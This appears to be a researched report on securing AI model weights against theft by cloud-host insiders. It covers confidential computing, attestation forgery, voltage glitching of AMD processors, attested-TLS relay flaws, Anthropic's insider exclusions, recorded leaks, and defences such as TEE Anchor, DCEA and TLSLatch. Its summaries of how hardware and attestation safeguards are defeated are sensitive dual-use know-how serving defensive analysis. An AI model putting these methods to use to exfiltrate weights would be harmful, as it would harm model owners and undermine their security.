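Max Hodak replied on Twitter that the damage from exposure would far exceed any gain, and that executives would risk prison. Habryka agreed that such a theft was unlikely, but cited Volkswagen's emissions fraud as evidence that large companies sometimes take such risks. He guessed there was about a 6% chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year.

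The figures are invented for illustration, and Hodak is probably right that a large company has far more to lose than in this example. But the result depends heavily on the chance of detection. If that chance were 1% instead of 10%, the break-even loss would be 300% of the company's value, more than its shareholders could lose. A forged attestation report that a KMS records as an ordinary key release could make detection very unlikely. A host's reputation is therefore a weaker safeguard against this method than against a theft that leaves obvious traces.

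### AWS's promise about its own operators

A host can also restrict what its staff can do. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this as an optional guarantee on top of the TEE, and give Amazon's Nitro System as an example. Nitro, which AWS launched in 2017, moves virtualisation, storage and networking to dedicated hardware and a minimal hypervisor. All modern virtual machines on Amazon's EC2 service run on it, including those that do not use confidential computing.

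AWS states that no person or system can log in to a Nitro server, read a virtual machine's memory or read customer data on encrypted storage. Staff who maintain a server can use only a limited set of administrative commands, none of which gives access to customer data. The system checks their authority and logs each command. AWS says that even its most privileged operators cannot bypass these restrictions. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, AWS also makes this commitment contractually, in its service terms.

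They also note that outsiders find such restrictions hard to verify. AWS hired NCC Group to review Nitro in late 2022. Redford (2023), in *Public Report*, describes it as an architecture review focused on specific claims about Nitro's administrative commands. In a passage that AWS quotes, NCC Group says that "as a matter of design" it found no gaps that would compromise those claims.

A design review can establish that the system, as described, has no command for reading a customer's memory. It is much weaker evidence that every production server follows the design, or that nobody at Amazon could install a different version. AWS has since described its own formal verification of the Nitro hypervisor, which is a mathematical proof that the software behaves as specified. This is stronger evidence about the code, but it comes from the company making the promise. AWS still cites NCC Group's work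 as independent validation, and no later outside review of the operator guarantee appears to be public.

Nitro's guarantee differs from memory encryption mainly in whom the model owner has to trust. With SEV-SNP or TDX, AMD or Intel, rather than the cloud provider, makes the chip that encrypts the memory, and the model owner can check a signature that leads back to the chipmaker. Amazon designs the Nitro system, writes its software and controls its updates. Amazon's own TEE, Nitro Enclaves, provides attestation, but according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the enclave gets its report from the hypervisor, so the model owner still has to trust the host.

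| Insider | Nitro's operator restrictions | Memory encryption with attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Remote administrator | Has no login and no command that reads customer data | Sees only ciphertext, unless they can exploit a flaw |
| On-site insider | The promise covers logins and commands; it does not mention hardware probes | Gets ciphertext from stolen modules, but may succeed with an interposer |
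| Provider as an institution | Controls the design and could change it | Can't read memory by changing a policy, but has custody of the chips |

A model owner has good reason to want both protections. The software attacks on SEV-SNP start with an insider who controls the hypervisor, and often the start-up firmware too. If Nitro works as described, an ordinary administrator never gets that control. Memory encryption still helps if someone compromises the hypervisor despite these restrictions. Neither protection is a reliable defence against a skilled technician who can open the server.

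### Insiders in Anthropic's security commitments

AI companies also decide which insiders they intend to stop. Anthropic has revised its position on this several times in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. From 2025, its most capable models had to meet the ASL-3 security standard, which was intended to protect the weights against most attackers.

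According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the standard originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025 the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. It defined a sophisticated insider as someone who had persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who could request temporary access. The change excluded the insiders best placed to steal the weights, and the only insiders the standard still covered were basic ones, who had no such access and could not request it.

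It was unclear whether a cloud provider's staff counted as insiders. Habryka argued that weights are no more secure than the provider that hosts them, and that Anthropic's promise to protect against corporate espionage teams did not exempt teams at its cloud providers. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections to cloud environments too. According to Habryka, Clinton later said the May change resolved the objection.

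Another Anthropic representative said that a theft backed by a host's executives was out of scope, and understood "insiders" to include people at partner companies. Habryka considered this an unnatural reading that would expand the group of sophisticated insiders from perhaps 50–100 people to 2,000–3,000. The representative had assumed that the definition meant authorised access to the weights, and doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had it. But the policy referred to access to the *systems* that process the weights, and the representative did not know why.

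This distinction matters for a rogue administrator, who may control a server without having permission to read anything on it. Unless such a person counted as a sophisticated insider, whom Anthropic had excluded, Anthropic had promised strong protection against someone the available hardware did not reliably stop.

Version 3.0 of the policy replaced this structure in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but this does not by itself extend them to the sophisticated insiders whom ASL-3 had excluded. It also plans to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by human and AI insiders. Such monitoring could catch an Anthropic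 employee, but it would help less against a host's technician, whose actions may appear only in the host's records.

The recommendations for the industry go much further. Once AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, they call for security roughly equivalent to RAND's SL4. They also call for developers to show that malicious insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive, would not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

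Even they contain an exception that could apply to a host. Companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". The exception is reasonable if the aim is to prevent catastrophic misuse, since a regulated rival is less dangerous than a terrorist group. It does little to help a model owner who also wants to prevent commercial theft by a host that trains competing models.

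Anthropic (2026) added goals for data-centre physical security and platform security to its Frontier Safety Roadmap on 19 October, saying these matter more as it builds its own data centres and runs more work directly on physical servers. It aims to complete a strong majority of its listed security improvements by July 2027. The company had built prototype environments to test work under extreme security practices, but had focused on how much these practices reduced productivity rather than on corresponding physical controls. The roadmap sets public goals, not firm commitments, and the published version omits details that might help an attacker.

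### Recorded cases

The best-known prosecution for stealing AI secrets involved an employee of the company that owned them. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips, and the software that coordinates them, to a personal account. Google had given Ding access to such material for work. Confidential computing would have made little difference, because engineers have to read design documents, and a TEE protects a running program's memory, not files on an employee's laptop.

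In January 2024 an unknown user posted the weights of a language model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. The customer had received a copy that its staff could read.

Confidential computing might well have prevented this leak, because the employee would have had to break a TEE or its attestation instead of copying a file. Someone with physical access to the server might still have managed it, but building an interposer takes much more skill and determination than copying a file. The case therefore supports using confidential computing to stop casual copying more than it supports relying on it against a well-prepared thief.

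In a third case, contractors gained access to models but did not take their weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, outside their assigned work. They could use the models for several weeks, and Mythos Preview for about two of those weeks. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

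A TEE would not have stopped them, because a model running correctly inside one still responds to anyone with a valid credential. The incident also shows that an AI company may need an outsider to tell it about misuse of its own systems. Misuse of a host's systems should be even harder for the model owner to detect, because the owner does not control the logs.

### The absence of a public weight theft from a TEE

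There appears to be no public case of anyone breaking a TEE to steal an AI model's weights. This is weak evidence that the protection works, partly because few companies have confirmed that they use TEEs to hide valuable weights from a host. A thief may also have easier options, such as an employee's credentials or an unencrypted copy on a training server.

A theft with a copied endorsement key could also go unnoticed, particularly at a host that already stores the encrypted weights. The Mistral leak became public because someone posted the model online. A rival company or a state would have good reason to use stolen weights privately.

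A simple calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that such a theft has occurred, and that the public would learn of only one theft in five. After hearing of none, they should lower their estimate to

(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 8%.

The starting figures are only examples, but the estimate will change little whenever most thefts would stay secret.

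Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, a June 2026 policy proposal, classes the unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident". A common definition would make companies' records easier to compare, but companies can record only the thefts they detect.

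## Defences and how far they have been tested

A model owner may never find out about a theft that used a forged attestation report, so the defences have to prevent it. Engineers can strengthen the chip, prove who operates it or secure the connection that carries the key. The model owner can restrict when the KMS releases the key, and the host can restrict who touches the servers. Researchers have measured how fast several of these defences run, but have published far fewer attempts to break them.

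### Protecting the secure processor from glitches

The Berlin researchers who glitched AMD's secure processor in 2021 saw two ways to protect future chips. AMD could stop attackers from running their own code on the secure processor, or make the keys useless to that code. Either change would obstruct an on-site insider. It would also help against a remote administrator or a dishonest provider, who could otherwise use a key from a chip bought elsewhere.

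A glitch detector monitors the chip's power supply and can shut the chip down if the voltage drops suspiciously. Smartcards commonly contain one. The researchers thought a design in an Nvidia patent was promising. It divides a chip into areas with separate power supplies, and a circuit in each area monitors the voltage in the others. But they warned that a particular detector might miss some glitch shapes that can cause errors.

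They rejected authenticating the commands that control the voltage regulator, because someone with access to the motherboard could replace the regulator. They also doubted that moving the regulator inside the chip would be enough, since electromagnetic pulses can cause errors too. The group's experiment a year later only partly supports this doubt. Pulses worked very well on a desktop processor but had no effect at its normal supply voltage, so an internal regulator might have hindered that attack as well.

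AMD could also harden the boot code. The ROM program could check each result twice, count its steps to detect a skipped one, and represent "valid" and "invalid" by numbers that differ in many bits, so that a single flipped bit can't turn one into the other. These precautions help against errors from any cause, but they slow the program down. They make a successful attack less likely but can't rule it out, because nobody has a model of every error a fault can produce.

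A rough calculation shows how much a second check might help. The best settings on Zen 3 succeeded in 0.129% of attempts. If an attacker had to cause two such errors during one start-up, and the two were independent, the success rate would be

0.00129² ≈ 0.0000017.

At 1,100 attempts an hour, the attacker would wait about 23 days instead of 42 minutes for a success. A host should notice a server that fails to start for three weeks. The wait would be shorter if a single glitch could disrupt both checks.

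The researchers proposed deriving the endorsement key from a hash of the firmware instead of its version number, to make the keys useless to an attacker's code. This should also stop the attack that used SEV's debugging command to read memory, because customers would reject reports from a server with altered firmware. Each update would inconveniently require a new key, and the researchers conceded that outsiders could not fully judge whether the scheme would suit AMD's firmware. Nvidia's GPUs already work in a similar way, so the principle is practical in a commercial chip.

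AMD does not appear to have adopted it. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, September 2026), a draft about flaws in attested connections, still describes AMD's endorsement key as depending on the chip's secrets and a firmware version. AMD also doesn't seem to have published what protection against glitches, if any, its Zen 4 and Zen 5 server chips contain. The bulletin that Vulners copied reports a voltage attack on a Zen 4 desktop chip, so a model owner can't assume that a newer generation is safe. The extra signature check that blocks MilanLaunchy on the newer server chips isn't evidence that they resist glitches.

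### Proof of who operates the machine

AMD can't change the ROM program in existing processors, so several schemes instead try to prove that a chip belongs to an organisation that keeps attackers away from it.

One scheme uses the provider's signing key, which AMD calls the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). Sakurai explains that the provider requests the key for a particular processor and firmware version, so a valid signature links the attestation report to the provider. The scheme works only with SEV-SNP, and AMD's documentation does not make clear whether organisations other than cloud providers can use it.

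Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE) let any owner vouch for its machines. The owner collects an identifier from each machine and signs a certificate that contains it. A customer then checks that the certificate Intel issued for that machine contains the same identifier. Intel ships POE with its attestation software, but only for SGX and TDX.

TEE Anchor, Sakurai's proposal from September 2026, applies the same idea to chips from several makers. It has two stages:

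1. The provider reads the chip's unique identifier from an attestation report or the chip maker's certificate. It verifies that evidence and signs its own certificate containing the identifier.
2. The customer checks a server's attestation report in the usual way, then checks the provider's certificate and compares the two identifiers.

The comparison should work even against a thief with a stolen signing key, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to one chip. If the thief took the key from a processor bought in a shop, the forged report points to an identifier the provider never registered. The provider can also revoke its own certificate for a machine without waiting for AMD or Intel to act.

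Sakurai built a prototype that added about 5.2 milliseconds to verification on TDX and 5.5 on SGX. Verifying AMD and Arm evidence took less than 10 milliseconds, although the Arm test used an emulator because no production hardware was available. Sakurai argues that the design defeats forged reports from other machines, but does not report any attempt to deceive the prototype.

Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which Rezabek and colleagues proposed in 2025, also tries to verify the host's software. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records fingerprints of the software a machine starts and signs the record. On a server with Intel TDX, the stronger version works as follows:

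1. At start-up, the processor records the host's firmware, hypervisor and virtual TPM in the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM, a software version for virtual machines, receives a signing key that works only while the host matches an approved record.
3. The confidential VM puts a hash of that key in its own attestation report.
4. The customer checks both signatures, the provider's certificate for the physical TPM, and whether the two sets of measurements agree.

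Two machines running identical software produce identical measurements, so a customer needs the certificate to tell which one supplied the evidence.

Rezabek and colleagues built DCEA on bare-metal servers at Google Cloud, where the customer rents a whole machine and can install the hypervisor. They also proved mathematically that it detects attempts to combine evidence from different machines, assuming that nobody can tamper with the hardware or forge its signatures. On ordinary rented virtual machines, the provider also runs the virtual TPM, so the customer has to trust the provider more.

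DCEA is the only one of the four schemes that directly targets a remote administrator who replaces the hypervisor. Rezabek and colleagues point out that under POE alone, an insider could run a modified hypervisor on hardware with a valid endorsement. But DCEA requires the customer to know which hypervisor to approve, and the researchers say the host's software should be open source so that others can check it. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the measurements taken after start-up that DCEA needs, so the scheme is unavailable on AMD servers, where researchers have demonstrated most of the attacks by a malicious hypervisor.

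| Scheme | Evidence of the operator | Processors | Stage reached | Insiders it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLEK | The provider's own signing key | AMD SEV-SNP | Available to cloud providers | Anyone using a chip from outside the fleet |
| POE | The owner's signature on a machine identifier | Intel SGX and TDX | Shipped by Intel | Anyone using a chip from outside the fleet |
| DCEA | A TPM record and the provider's certificate | Intel TDX | Prototype, with a proof | The same, and a remote administrator who alters the host's software |
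| TEE Anchor | The organisation's signature on a chip identifier | AMD, Intel and Arm | Prototype, measured for speed | Anyone using a chip from outside the fleet |

Sakurai presents speed as an important advantage over DCEA, citing about 300 milliseconds for a signed record from a virtual TPM and 550 from a physical one. That delay matters to a service that verifies a server for every new user, but it hardly matters to a model owner who releases a key once, when a server starts. Loading a terabyte of weights at 10 gigabits per second takes about 800 seconds, so 550 milliseconds adds about 0.07%. A better objection is that a TPM is another device that can fail. Sakurai cites TPM-Fail, an earlier attack on TPMs that needed no physical access.

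All these schemes aim to reject a forged report from a machine outside the provider's fleet, such as a report signed with a key that an employee extracted at home. But Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the provider's own machines, including access gained through poor management or tampering before delivery. Rezabek and colleagues likewise assume that the provider prevents physical attacks. If an insider puts an interposer in a registered server, the server's identifier is still genuine and matches the provider's certificate.

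Software attacks can cause the same problem. Sakurai excludes flaws in the trusted hardware and firmware, arguing that attestation reveals the known ones and that an unknown one would defeat the TEE regardless. BadFuse is a counterexample because it is publicly known, yet an attestation report can't show that someone has used it. A remote administrator who extracted the root seed of a registered chip would also pass the identifier check.

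The provider, or an employee who controls its registration system, can also certify any machine it chooses. An alternative is the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations that keeps a shared registry of chips and their locations. According to Sakurai, members may have to witness a machine in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority must approve each addition. Sakurai regards this as costly compared with TEE Anchor, but it gives a model owner who distrusts the provider some protection, because other organisations can refuse to endorse the provider's claim.

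### Connections that end at the wrong machine

The KMS must also verify that the machine receiving the key is the one that produced the report. Many confidential services use attested TLS, which adds attestation to the encrypted connection. In July 2026 SC Media described research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden that found weaknesses in this combination and covers two different attacks.

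The first is diversion, which *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examined in Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard. In TLS, a server normally proves its identity with a certificate for a long-term key. Both protocols instead send attestation evidence, which shows what software the server runs but not which server it is. An attacker can therefore redirect the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. This does little harm if every such TEE is sound, because the connection still ends at an approved program. But an attacker who has compromised one such TEE, anywhere in the world, could use it against all connections of this kind.

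The second is a relay attack, in which the client accepts genuine evidence from one machine while communicating with another. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues studied attestation during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which two computers agree on encryption keys. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, including the server's public key and random numbers from the client. None tied it securely to the key that encrypts the application's data.

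The attacker needs more than control of the network for this. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), a vulnerability record for the confidential AI system Cocos AI, the attacker may be able to extract the server's temporary TLS key. The record listed no known exploitation in March 2026. Sakurai argues that such a leak would require a physical attack or a bug in the customer's software. Sardar and colleagues disagree, pointing out that poor random numbers could make the key predictable. They cite AMD Zen 5 processors that could return insufficiently random values while signalling success, but do not claim that this exposed a key in any attested TLS product.

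The record rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.3 for BadRAM. Sardar and colleagues conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. The scores are poor evidence for that ranking because some attacks have no score, including TEE.fail, which recovered signing keys from Intel servers. The withdrawals that followed the research are better evidence that the flaw is serious. The draft standard was withdrawn in July 2026, and Privasys, a supplier of confidential-computing software, retired its affected code in September. At that time, Sardar and colleagues still considered Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI system vulnerable.

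The Pattern Labs and Anthropic design has some protection, because only the loader's private key can decrypt the message containing the data key. The findings therefore matter to a model owner mainly when an attacker has already broken a TEE or obtained a key from inside it.

Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake, when the evidence can include a value that depends on the connection's secret keys. Privasys moved to this method. Van Lare, of the confidential-computing company Anjuna, proposes a pattern called attest-then-provision. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (2026), Van Lare argues that the flaw lies in how services tie attestation to a connection, not in the hardware. This is consistent with the research, but Van Lare also promotes Anjuna's product as already safe.

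TLSLatch is a remedy that its developers have built and measured. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, use the fresh pair of keys that a server creates for each connection. The server sends the public half, *Y*, during the handshake, and its attestation report contains

*b* = H(server role, key type, *Y*)

where H is a hash function. The client calculates *b* from the *Y* it received and holds back its data until it has verified a report with the same value. An attacker who has stolen the server's long-term certificate key still lacks the private half of *Y*, so they can't read the data.

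The team tested TLSLatch on a server with confidential-computing hardware from the Chinese chip maker Hygon, with clients on Linux, Windows and macOS. TLSLatch added between 2.9 and 5.8 milliseconds to a small request. The server could handle only about 270 verified connections per second, because the hardware needed more than 3 milliseconds to produce each report. That rate should be enough for a KMS that releases keys only when servers start. A faster mode handled almost 2,900 connections per second but confirmed them in batches, and the oldest connection in each batch waited more than four seconds on average. That mode is unsuitable for releasing a data key, because the key would be sent before the connection was confirmed.

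It is unclear whether TLSLatch would satisfy critics such as Sardar and colleagues, who argue that evidence must involve a secret shared by both ends to prevent relay attacks. TLSLatch attests a public value instead, and Gu and colleagues rely on the protected VM to keep the matching private value secret. They also assume in their security argument that nobody can forge attestation evidence. TLSLatch therefore addresses a remote administrator who redirects traffic or steals a certificate key, but not any insider who has a stolen endorsement key.

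### Rules for releasing the key

A model owner can apply other protections without waiting for new hardware or a new protocol. The most important is to run the KMS outside the host, so that the host's staff can't rewrite its rules. Germany's federal office for information security warned in a statement to The Register, reproduced by Sardar and colleagues, that confidential computing does not remove a customer's dependence on other services, such as key management.

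Open-source software can reduce the work of running a KMS. The All Systems Go! talk abstract *Disk encryption using attestation for Confidential VMs* (2026) describes a key broker that creates a random disk key when a confidential VM first starts. At later starts, the broker releases the same key only after verifying the VM. In 2026 the developers were still adding support for this to several existing programs. This protects against a remote administrator who copies the disk, but the VM can't restart if the broker is unavailable. The broker also accepts any attestation report that passes its checks, so an attacker with a convincing forgery would still get the key.

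A list of accepted chips would block a key stolen from a processor that isn't on it, but the owner has to update the list whenever the host replaces a processor, or a legitimate server will fail to start. Sardar and colleagues report that participants in the internet standards discussions asked how a customer would obtain the chips' identifiers. The owner could avoid relying on the host for them by recording them when the servers arrive, but this requires someone to be present and to control any later replacements.

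The owner can also keep the KMS offline between uses, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggested for especially dangerous models. Suppose that it starts new servers four times a month and connects the KMS for ten minutes each time. A thief could reach the service for

40 ÷ 43,200 ≈ 0.09%

of a 30-day month. This is a strong restriction on an outsider. It is weaker against the host's staff, because they start the servers and know when the KMS will be online. The price is slower recovery, since a server that crashes at night has to wait for someone to reconnect the KMS.

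Limiting the number of key releases can help the owner detect a theft, but it doesn't prevent one. If the owner expects 20 new servers, it can set the KMS to stop after 20 releases. A thief needs only one, but if the thief uses one of the 20, a genuine server will go without its key and the owner will have a reason to investigate. The owner should therefore compare the KMS log with the servers that begin to answer requests, using its own records where possible. No published experiment appears to have tested how reliably this comparison would expose a forged request.

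Revocation is fast once the owner knows which chip to block. In Sakurai's tests, checking a list of revoked machines added less than a millisecond. Revocation does not help if nobody has noticed that a signing key was stolen, or if the data key has already been released.

### Controls inside the data centre

The host has to provide most of the protection against an on-site insider. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that their DDRop board takes minutes to install, so controls have to cover short maintenance visits as well as long ones. A guard who checks badges at the entrance can't see what a technician does inside a server.

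One option is to require two people for every visit to a server. If 1% of technicians were willing to help a thief, and the host paired them at random, both members of a pair would be willing in about

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%

of visits. The percentages are only illustrative, and the second person has to know enough to recognise an unauthorised board. The rule roughly doubles the staff time for each repair. It also offers no protection if the provider as an institution orders the tampering, because the provider chooses both people.

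Tamper-evident seals can reveal that someone has opened a server, which an attestation report may not. They help most if the host checks them before the KMS releases the key, since finding a broken seal afterwards can't undo the release. Someone independent of the technicians also has to inspect the seals. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted certifier could use tamper-evident enclosures and intrusion records to vouch for machines outside a large cloud, but they did not build or test such a system.

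Inspection at the data centre may come too late if someone tampered with the machine during delivery. Sakurai notes that an organisation can reset some of an Intel machine's attestation data at installation, which makes information copied earlier less useful. An AMD chip's root seed is permanent, so a reset can't help if someone has already extracted it. The buyer would need a trustworthy supply chain or a different chip.

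A dedicated facility, either a locked room in the host's data centre or a separate building, limits who can reach the servers. RAND treats the locked room as a minimum for its SL4 storage rules. The model owner loses some of the flexibility of renting because it can no longer move work to whichever server is free, and repairs may take longer if fewer technicians have access. There is little public evidence of how much security this adds. Researchers have tested interposers and voltage glitches on laboratory machines, but nobody appears to have published a trial of whether two-person access, seals or a locked room would stop an insider from installing the hardware for these attacks.

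The model owner could also build its own data centre. It would no longer have to trust a host's staff, but it would have to apply the same controls to its own technicians.
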